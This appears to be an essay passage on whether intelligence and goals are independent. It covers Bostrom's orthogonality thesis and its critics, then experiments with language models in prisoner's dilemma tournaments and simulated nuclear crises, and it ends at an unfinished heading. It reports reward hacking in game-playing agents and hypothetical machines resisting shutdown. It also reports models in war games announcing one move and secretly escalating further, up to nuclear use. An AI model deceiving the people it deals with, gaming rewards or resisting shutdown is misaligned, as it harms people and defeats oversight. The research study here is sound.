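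A few points are missing from the graph. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to how an agent makes decisions to count as the agent's own, and that connection may take some processing power. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom added that the thesis is about which agents are possible, and that some may be much harder to build than others. He suspected that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

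Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, because no amount of knowledge could then give the machine a new desire. Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he offered three ways for the thesis to be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

- The machine might have a standing desire for paperclips that is strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
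- It might become as intelligent as we like without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Its makers might build it so strangely that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, and still be able to point it at any goal.

The first is the most convincing, since people often know they ought to do one thing but want to do another more. The third is hard to assess, because it is unclear how anything could reason about means and ends without a state that works like a desire.

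Bostrom also considers a character from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, because he may be excellent at planning how to move all his pains to Tuesdays.

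### What the definition takes for granted

If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, it is not surprising that a highly intelligent agent can have a silly goal. Similarly, if a good runner is a fast one, an extremely good runner can go the wrong way. This doesn't refute someone who thinks a good runner also follows the course, because she is using a different definition.

The orthogonality thesis therefore can't show that the instrumental definition is right. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having will call the paperclip maximiser immensely capable and not very intelligent, and nothing in Bostrom's argument forces her to change her mind. He is open about this. He says he chose the definition because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and he allows that a machine could satisfy it and still fall short of full rationality. (Stanovich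 uses the two words almost the other way round, and counts success in reaching one's goals as rationality.)

The thesis could still be false even on Bostrom's definition, because it might be impossible to become very good at planning without acquiring particular goals. Most of his critics argue for something like this, but the oldest objection is to the definition itself.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

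In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. He describes *cleverness* as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. *Practical wisdom* requires both cleverness and a good goal, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

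Aristotle's reason is that we work out what to do by starting from a premise about what is best and then looking for the means, and only a good person sees the right premise. Wickedness, he says, distorts our view of it. On his account, a swindler might reason flawlessly but start from the mistaken premise that money is the best thing in life.

In an earlier chapter, Aristotle says that a clever bad man, such as the swindler, will get what he sets out to get. In one sense he has deliberated correctly, but what he gets is a great evil. Aristotle therefore distinguishes deliberating well towards a particular end from deliberating well without qualification, which means succeeding at the end that really is best. By this standard, the paperclip maximiser deliberates superbly about how to make paperclips, but it doesn't deliberate well without qualification, because making paperclips isn't the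 best end.

Good intentions aren't enough either. Aristotle compares someone with a naturally good character but no understanding to a strong man who cannot see and falls harder because of his strength.

This is the oldest clear version of the strong claim. Aristotle keeps the quality of the calculation the same, changes the goal, and gives a reason to think that an excellence of thought has been lost. He places cleverness and practical wisdom in the same part of the soul, the part that forms opinions, so he treats the difference between them as intellectual and not only moral. A rational-choice theorist may answer that she uses "intelligence" to mean cleverness, and that Aristotle has conceded her point by giving cleverness a separate name. She can also cite his remark that virtue makes us aim at the right target while practical wisdom finds the means, which closely resembles her division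 between goals and reasoning.

Aristotle's argument also assumes that there is a fact about what is best for human beings, and that a bad person is wrong about it. Anyone who doubts that there is such a fact will think the bad person differs in taste rather than being in error. Even if the fact exists, it is about human beings, so a further argument would be needed to show that a machine with no human needs is mistaken about its own good.

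*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) revives the distinction for AI, with the formula "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." On this view, wisdom is judging whether a goal deserves pursuit at all, and more computing power won't supply it. The paper argues in part that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. That is true, but an Aristotelian who counts good goals as part of intelligence already rejects the thesis, so the argument won't persuade her.

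Lin and Aristotle both want more than calculation to count towards intelligence, but Lin can't borrow much from Aristotle. Lin writes that foundational beliefs need not be correct, and he looks for behaviour that is coherent, distinctive and recognisable. The paperclip maximiser does well on all three criteria. It never wavers, it would endorse every decision it has made, and its work is easy to recognise as its own. It therefore has a good claim to be "someone" by Lin's standard, although it would be merely smart by Aristotle's.

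### The soldier and the general

A more recent objection is that people who warn about the paperclip maximiser use both meanings of "intelligence" without noticing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument for AI risk like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
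3. Therefore, superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

They accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first premise, it means *general* intelligence, which is what people have, only more of it. This includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. In the second premise, intelligence is only *instrumental*, the ability to reach a given goal.

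Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to the general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that thinks only like the soldier is no threat to humanity. Programs that play Go far better than any human have no information about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that could realise these things could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing its opponent would hurt him.

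Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishes between being able to have a thought and having a motive to act on it. A machine that wants only to win a game may well be able to think about morality, and could write an excellent essay on why a promise matters more than a game. But thoughts that don't help it win give it no reason to act differently. It could also reconsider its final goal, but would usually have no motive to change it, because a machine with a new goal would do less to achieve the old one. On this reading, the orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent cares about and leaves open how well it understands morality.

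The comparison with the army helps Müller and Cannon less than it seems to. The general who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war, so her wider view is instrumental too. They need a general who concludes that the war isn't worth winning. Such people have existed, and Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans do reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones.

Dung's first answer is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't alter. This is doubtful, since a hunger striker still feels hungry but no longer treats food as what matters most. Dung's second answer is that people and machines may differ, because in many current systems a training process fixes the goal independently of the system's reasoning.

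Another, simpler difference is that people care about many things, often vaguely, and these things conflict. A general can turn against the war because she also cares about her soldiers. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it when it arrives. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who loves another, or to experience being a parent. In both cases, one value gives the person a reason to change another. The paperclip maximiser has one precise goal and no other values to weigh against it. Müller and Cannon's point might therefore hold for a machine with many loosely defined values but not for the paperclip maximiser.

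They did foresee a reply like Dung's, writing that a machine could perhaps see that its goals are wrong but lack any motivation to act on that. They thought this claim would need a good deal of argument, and that anyone who relied on it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Dung thinks the orthogonality thesis has meant this from the start.

### Would enough understanding correct bad goals?

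Philosophers who believe in moral truths can argue more directly that intelligence leads to good goals. Dung takes this argument from a 2018 paper by Olle Häggström. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could discover them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view that philosophers call *moral internalism*. If all three are true, a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would learn that it ought not to turn people into paperclips, and would be motivated to stop.

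None of these premises is eccentric. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% rejected or leaned against it. But Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who hold both views may be far below 41%. Many internalists hold a weaker version of internalism, in which moral judgements motivate only those who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser might be neither.

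Dung's main reply grants the strong version. A professor of ethics might write brilliant papers about duty and feel no inclination to do her own duty. Internalists allow that such a person could exist, but they say that when she writes "I ought to keep my promise", she isn't sincerely making a moral judgement, perhaps because she means only that other people would call it her duty. Their view is about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that knowledge will improve her conduct. Similarly, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that the machine wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

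A believer in moral truths can still object that if the machine can't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, it fails to grasp a truth, which sounds like a limit on its intelligence. A forum post, *The domain of orthogonality*, argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. Bostrom answers that a machine could be perfect at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts fully.

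Whether an agent that lacks a faculty for perceiving moral truths is less intelligent depends on what that faculty would be like. A colour-blind physicist may know everything about wavelengths without ever seeing red, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for it. Someone who can't see that a conclusion follows from its premises does seem less intelligent. If moral blindness is like colour blindness, the paperclip maximiser's intelligence is intact, but if it is more like failing to follow an argument, Aristotle was right to count it against the swindler's thinking. Even if moral truths exist, that doesn't settle which comparison is better.

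### Possible machines and likely ones

Intelligence and decency might also tend to occur together in practice, even if it is possible in principle to have one without the other. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is some evidence of a link, but many of those scientists had fled the Nazis or lived in countries at war with them.

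The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. He cites research on psychopaths, who show some problems with thinking as well as with conscience. If he is right, engineers couldn't easily remove a machine's moral sense without damaging its general ability to solve problems. He doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

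*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument from biology. Living things evolved their knowledge and values together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is plausible for animals. Bostrom had made a similar point but drew the opposite conclusion about machines. He argued that we could expect an alien to care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, because it too would have evolved, but a machine designed by engineers need not care about any of these.

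The clearest evidence for Dung's view comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Programmers can choose almost any rule for giving out the reward, and the program will get better at earning it. Some programs trained on video games have learned to go round in circles, very skilfully, because this scores more than playing the game. Dung admits that this may not extend to a machine that can handle a wide range of real tasks, because perhaps only some reward rules can produce such broad ability.

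Research on language models has given his opponents new arguments. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests how models would handle dilemmas from science fiction, reports results that appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis. It suggests that general abilities naturally bring common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a standard example of a goal gone wrong, in which a simple program collects keys and ignores the chests they open. It observes that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake.

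Dung would expect a capable machine to be able to explain the mistake whatever its goals were. How the machine behaves when collecting keys is rewarded would be better evidence. Language models also don't show what intelligence alone does to goals, because their good sense could come from the human writing they learn from or from the human feedback developers then use to train them further.

The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who warn about AI of arguing only that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, then writing as if it were likely. The criticism is fair where it applies, but their opponents sometimes make a similar mistake by treating evidence that such machines are unlikely as proof that they are impossible. Only the possibility matters for defining intelligence, because one brilliant machine with an absurd goal would show that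 high intelligence doesn't require good goals, even if every other brilliant machine were kind.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might find that kindness serves its own goals, it might have a benevolent disposition that lasts, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each is either insufficient or unlikely to work unless the designers plan for it.

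### When an agent's concepts change

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, doubts that an agent's goals can be separated neatly from its understanding, as both sides have so far assumed. She rejects the view that all highly intelligent agents would end up wanting the same things. She also rejects a strong form of orthogonality, which holds that combining a given goal with a given level of intelligence is never harder than the goal itself requires. In her view, which would be a slanting line on Bostrom's graph, becoming more intelligent tends to change what an agent values without bringing every agent to the same values.

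Her best argument is that an agent has to represent its goal in some terms, and may give up those terms as it learns more. A sixteenth-century physician whose final goal is to keep her patients' four humours in balance might learn that there are no humours. If she really wanted healthy patients, she has only lost a theory about how to get them. But if she wanted balanced humours for their own sake, she has to find something in modern physiology to replace them, and her old goal doesn't determine what. Similarly, if the paperclip maximiser came to think about the world in terms of some unfamiliar physics, it would have to decide what still counts as a paperclip.

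Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into the new terms. Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory way to do this, and says she would change her mind about this argument if someone did.

Thinking can also change values without any new facts about the world. One of Taylor's examples is the argument that people are far too cautious about small bets. Suppose someone has always refused such bets but starts accepting them after reading Rabin's proof of what refusing them implies about large ones. She may have come to care less about small losses, or she may have discovered that she never cared about them as much as she thought. Neither description is clearly wrong, and it is hard to say which part of her change was learning.

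Taylor adds a mathematical point about what behaviour can reveal. Ann, the driver who takes the motorway, puts the chance of a jam at 0.1 and minds every minute equally. Take another driver, Dora, who puts the chance at 0.2. On mornings with a jam, though, she minds each minute only four ninths as much, because everyone at her office is late. Her costs for the two roads are

$$\text{motorway: } 0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \times 60 \approx 21.3$$

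$$\text{side road: } 0.8 \times 26 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \times 26 \approx 23.1$$

Both figures are eight ninths of Ann's 24 and 26, and the same would be true of any other road, so Dora always chooses as Ann does. Part of a belief has moved into a value, and her choices don't show it. Since intelligence affects what an agent believes, Taylor infers that it probably affects values as well. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. One can answer, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, that Ann and Dora may still differ in ways their driving doesn't reveal.

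She also argues that intelligent agents will tend to have more coherent preferences, because a dealer can exploit incoherent ones. Bostrom had been more cautious. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a dealer, or refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and avoids the effort of making its preferences consistent. In any case, under the rational-choice account, coherence already counts in an agent's favour.

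Taylor describes her arguments as intuitive, not rigorous. She guesses that intelligence comes very close to determining what an agent values, though she admits she can't say exactly what she is guessing. The researcher Wei Dai replied that as long as advanced machines don't all end up with the same values, the values people give them matter as much as ever.

If Taylor is right, "inputs" is a poor word for values, because an agent would keep revising them through reasoning. Although that is a difficulty for the rational-choice account, it doesn't follow that having certain values is part of being intelligent. Children's vocabularies grow with age, so a large vocabulary is good evidence that a child is older, but having one isn't part of being older. Values that change as understanding grows could likewise be evidence of intelligence without being part of it.

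### Dropping the word

Some of the disagreement may be about the word "intelligence". The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which begins with William James's story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to face him. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once we agree on those facts, we can only argue about what "go round" means.

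The test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still find a sentence they disagree about. If they can, and the original dispute depended partly on that disagreement, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal. When each side has its own definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones. Let *intelligence*₁ be skill at reaching whatever goals one has, and let *intelligence*₂ be the same skill together with goals worth reaching. The paperclip maximiser has a great deal of *intelligence*₁ but lacks *intelligence*₂. Bostrom and Aristotle could both accept that sentence, provided they agreed that making paperclips isn't a goal worth reaching.

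They would also agree that the machine's skill at planning is a reason to expect a great many paperclips, and that learning its goal is worthless is no reason to expect fewer. Aristotle himself says that the clever bad man gets what he is after.

The two sides might disagree about what deserves praise. Aristotle praises cleverness only when it has a noble target. A rational-choice theorist could admire the machine's planning, as she might admire a safe-breaker's skill, and still condemn its goal. This raises the larger question of whether a goal can be worthless regardless of what anyone wants. The two sides may not be able to restate that question without words like "good" and "worth". Chalmers allows that some concepts may be so basic that we have no other words for them, and that a dispute about them can be real even when nobody can rephrase it. But this dispute is about ethics, and settling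 it wouldn't tell us how to use "intelligence".

The disagreement over whether understanding changes goals depends least on how "intelligence" is defined. Dung sees no reason why a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips should acquire any other goal. A believer in self-motivating moral truths expects its goals to improve, and Taylor expects them to change in ways that are hard to foresee. These are conflicting predictions about what would happen to the same machine as it learned more, so at most one of them is right under any definition.

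Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. With the word banned, a rational-choice theorist and Aristotle would still disagree at least about worthless goals. The theorist and Lin would have less left to disagree about. If Lin gives up the word and says that agents with a consistent style of their own are more like persons, the theorist has no particular reason to object.

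A dispute about what a word means can have practical consequences when the word expresses approval or disapproval. Chalmers makes this point about "torture" and "terrorism", and it also holds for "intelligence", which expresses approval. Stanovich's worry about stretching the word "intelligence" therefore applies to machines too. If the word covered good goals as well as skill, someone who heard that a machine was superintelligent might assume its goals were good. If it covers only skill, she still has to ask what its goals are. This is a better reason to prefer the instrumental definition than anything in the orthogonality thesis, but it concerns how to talk safely, and Aristotle could get the same benefit by calling the machine "clever".

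## Language models that choose differently in the same games

The paperclip maximiser is imaginary, but researchers can now give different language models the same goal in the same situation and see whether they choose differently. Language models are programs that learn to predict text by processing an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Google makes Gemini and Anthropic makes Claude.

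### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. If the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for defecting, so cooperating may earn more.

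In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments of the repeated game against ten simple programs and one another. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round and lasted at most 30 rounds. The models received this probability and the earlier moves, along with instructions to maximise their total score and explain each choice before making it.

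The chance of ending determines how much the future matters. Suppose a model plays against Grim Trigger, a program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. If the match ends after each round with probability *p*, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average, ignoring the 30-round limit. The expected scores are

$$\text{always cooperate: } \frac{3}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{always defect: } 5 + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

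When *p* is 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. When *p* is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3. The two choices earn the same when *p* is 50%.

Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies of each player, 24 in all, and ran for five phases. After each phase, players that had scored well gained copies, and lower-scoring players lost them. The "basic" models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

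| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | GPT cooperated | Gemini copies at the end | GPT copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Basic | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |
| Advanced, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3 | 2 |

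When matches were likely to end at once, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT cooperated more than it ever had and died out by the third phase. The only other survivors besides Gemini were eight copies of a program that opens by defecting and then repeats its opponent's last move. Gemini won the tournament, but it had helped lower the whole population's earnings. By then nearly every player was defecting and earning about 1 point a round, a third of what each player earns when both cooperate.

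### Strategic fingerprints

A model's overall rate of cooperation depends partly on whom it plays. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore also calculated what they call a "strategic fingerprint", which is how often a model cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. Like Lin's playstyle distance, this compares players in the same situation. In the seventh tournament, they added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed all the simple programs except two. The chance of ending was 10%, and the models cooperated at these rates:

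| Previous round | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperated | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Only the opponent defected | 62.6% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Only the model defected | 64.7% | 32.3% | 15.9% |
| Both players defected | 39.7% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

If we count the four rows equally, Lin's distance is 0.32 between Claude and Gemini, 0.18 between Claude and GPT, and 0.14 between GPT and Gemini. All three distances would be much smaller if common situations had more weight, because the models cooperated more than 92% of the time and behaved almost identically after both players cooperated. They differed mostly after someone defected. Forgiveness wasn't ruinous here, since Claude rose from four copies to five, while Gemini rose to six and GPT fell to three.

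The models' fingerprints changed with their opponents. In the earlier tournament with advanced models and a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated after only 15.5% of the rounds in which an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3% here. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less forgiving than GPT-4o mini in every tournament they both played. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so it is hard to tell how much the other differences were due to chance.

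### Style or mistake?

The descriptive claim concerns equally able agents, and these models probably weren't equally able. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models in each tier "functional equivalents" because the models fill similar places in their companies' ranges, but the researchers didn't match them on a test of ability. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, and models were improving quickly. The chess players are better evidence because they were all rated near 1900.

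In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, the models seem to differ more in skill than in style. In one of its explanations, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance but cooperated anyway, because this might build trust if the game continued. That was poor reasoning, since it had been told to maximise its score. Gemini also made a mistake in one of the rare cases where it cooperated, calculating that a match would last four rounds on average instead of one and a third.

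In its explanation, GPT-4o mini recommended cooperation as a way to get more points. This counts against defending it by saying that it valued cooperation more than points. Payne and Alloui-Cros think such explanations guide the moves, because the model writes the explanation before it moves and because what it writes about correlates with what it does. Gemini, for example, mentioned the length of the game more often than GPT and adjusted to it better. This pattern gives their view some support, but it could also appear if some other process in the model produced both the explanation and the move.

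### Newer models and shorter memories of company style

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a repeat with newer models. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions and bargaining. The models coordinated with another player at fairly similar rates, between 62% and 85%. Their scores for thinking several steps ahead ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

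Comparing those two models exaggerates the effect of style, because GPT-5 Nano is a very small model and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest in the study. The range was much narrower among large models, with GPT-5.4 cooperating 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%. The models also faced different opponents. The nine strongest played only against fixed programs, once per pairing, while the smaller ones also played one another. But opponents can't explain the whole difference, because after an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

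The models differed most clearly at the end of a match. Most of the games had ten rounds, and the models knew this, so nobody could punish a defection in round ten. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of such final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth.

Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but he accepts that it may not have applied the game theorist's reasoning to the last round. We can't tell from Claude's moves alone which explanation is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect. A researcher could learn more by first asking Claude which move would earn more points in round ten. If it answered correctly and then cooperated, it wouldn't be cooperating out of ignorance of the payoffs.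 It might have a different aim, as Ben does when he takes the slower road.

A company's models don't seem to keep the same style for long. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models were more trusting and Google's more ruthless. In Affonso's study, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku had forgiven most defections in the 2025 tournament, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of the defections it faced.

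The same model can behave quite differently in two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% of the time in the 2025 tournament with a 10% chance of ending, but 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games. Affonso's study had a known final round, different opponents and a different mix of games, which may explain the gap. If so, neither figure measures how cooperative the model is in general.

### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

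In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used imaginary wars instead of games played for points. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both leaders announced what they would do, then secretly chose their actual move from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline, and the others could run for up to 40 turns.

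| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All games against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk", Gemini a "madman" and GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde". At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once it reached the middle and upper parts of the list, it usually went further than it had said. Gemini made a show of being unpredictable. GPT-5.2 usually backed off when there was no deadline, using nuclear weapons in 17% of those games. With a deadline, it used them in every game, sometimes after many turns of restraint had led its opponent to expect that restraint to continue.

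The reversal in GPT-5.2's results was probably not just luck, even though it played only twelve games against rivals. If its six wins had fallen at random among those games, all six would have landed in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. It is less clear that the deadlines caused the reversal, because each deadline was part of a particular story that may also have affected the results, as Payne acknowledges.

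GPT-5.2 could have reversed its behavior without changing its values. A leader who hates both war and defeat might wait while there is time to recover and gamble when there isn't. Such a pattern can be stable, but someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged what GPT-5.2 would do under a deadline.

Some of Gemini's bravado may also have come from the role Payne gave it. His instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Claude, playing that leader against a copy of itself, also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation". But the role probably doesn't explain all of it, since Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Eight of the options involved conceding something, and none of the three models ever chose one, even when it was losing.

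### Asking the same question again

To test whether a model has stable values, researchers can repeat a question and change nothing, or only the order of the answers. Changing something that ought to matter, such as a deadline, can't show whether the values are stable. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model every question five times, shuffling the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

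Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different patterns of answers about crises. One model, GLM, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 23% of its crisis answers, while another, ERNIE, did so in 8%. But on average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, it sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one.

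The 43% makes the choices sound more erratic than they are. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question would give that answer all five times on only about 44% of them, because 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. A model, like a chess player, can have a steady tendency without always making the same choice. But a leader who asks only once might have received a different recommendation on another try. Of the nuclear recommendations from DeepSeek's model, 78% were in reply to questions that it also answered without making one.

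Jensen and colleagues also found that a model's tendencies in one area didn't carry over to another. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, but 69% of its answers on arms control rejected cooperation. A label such as "dove" would therefore be misleading. Recommendations also varied with the country the model was advising, and the average rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. That difference could be bias or sensible advice to countries with different policies, and the study can't establish which. The extra sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, raising DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and hardly changing some of the others.

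Smaller details can also affect how models play. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tested four recent models on the prisoner's dilemma while varying how the instructions described a player's character, how they framed the game and how they recorded earlier rounds. Changing only the format of the character description produced statistically significant differences in cooperation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a similar audit with 30 runs of each condition, repetition that the 2025 tournaments lacked.

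### Coherent on average

Other research suggests that larger models do have something like a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to their answers. The fit was good, and it was better for larger models, which also had fewer of the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. This agrees with Jessica Taylor's expectation that more intelligent agents tend to have more coherent preferences.

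Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) were more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They studied attempts to measure which culture's values a model shares, and found that the results changed greatly when the question format changed. Jensen and colleagues mention other studies in which models' answers to opinion surveys became closer to random when researchers shuffled the options.

These findings are partly compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question several times and in both orders, then combined the answers, which removes much of the noise that the sceptics measured. Averaging can recover a stable ranking even when individual answers vary, but it doesn't help if a different format changes the ranking itself. In that case, coherent answers to one type of question are only weak evidence of values that would guide a model elsewhere.

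Even if larger models are more coherent, two of them could rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. How well a utility function fits each model's preferences would not make one more intelligent than the other.

### How developers shape conduct

A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate an honest person or a swindler, depending on how the text begins. Developers narrow the range of characters with further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model makes some of these comparisons instead, using written principles. Instructions can then change how the trained model behaves without changing the model itself. For example, OpenAI let GPT-5 users choose personalities such as Cynic and Nerd.

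Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly explains the values and judgement the company hopes Claude will have, and includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Under the constitution, Claude may change its tone or play a part, but its underlying values should stay the same. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. Under the spec, models that carry out tasks should also stay within the scope they have agreed with the user.

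Publishing an aim for a model doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it. Affonso suspects that Anthropic's models explain their choices in similar ways because of constitutional AI, but he can't test this, since the companies' models differ in many other ways. Anthropic's models also didn't all cooperate at the same rate. Its two small Haiku models cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time, and its four larger models 69% to 71.5%.

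Changing one model's character and testing its ability before and after would be a better way to find out whether the two can be separated. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this with two fairly small models in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They identified patterns of internal activity that accompany traits such as flattery and malice, and used these patterns to weaken the traits. Weakening a trait in a finished model also lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge. Intervening during training instead prevented much of the change in character that training would otherwise have caused, with little or no loss of ability.

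This is what we would expect if character and ability are distinct but depend on some of the same mechanisms. The lower scores show that an engineer can't assume that values are a separate component, as in Russell's formula, where *U* can change while everything else stays the same. They don't show that malice is part of intelligence, just as a sedative that impairs thinking doesn't show that anxiety is.

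### A more capable model that OpenAI didn't release

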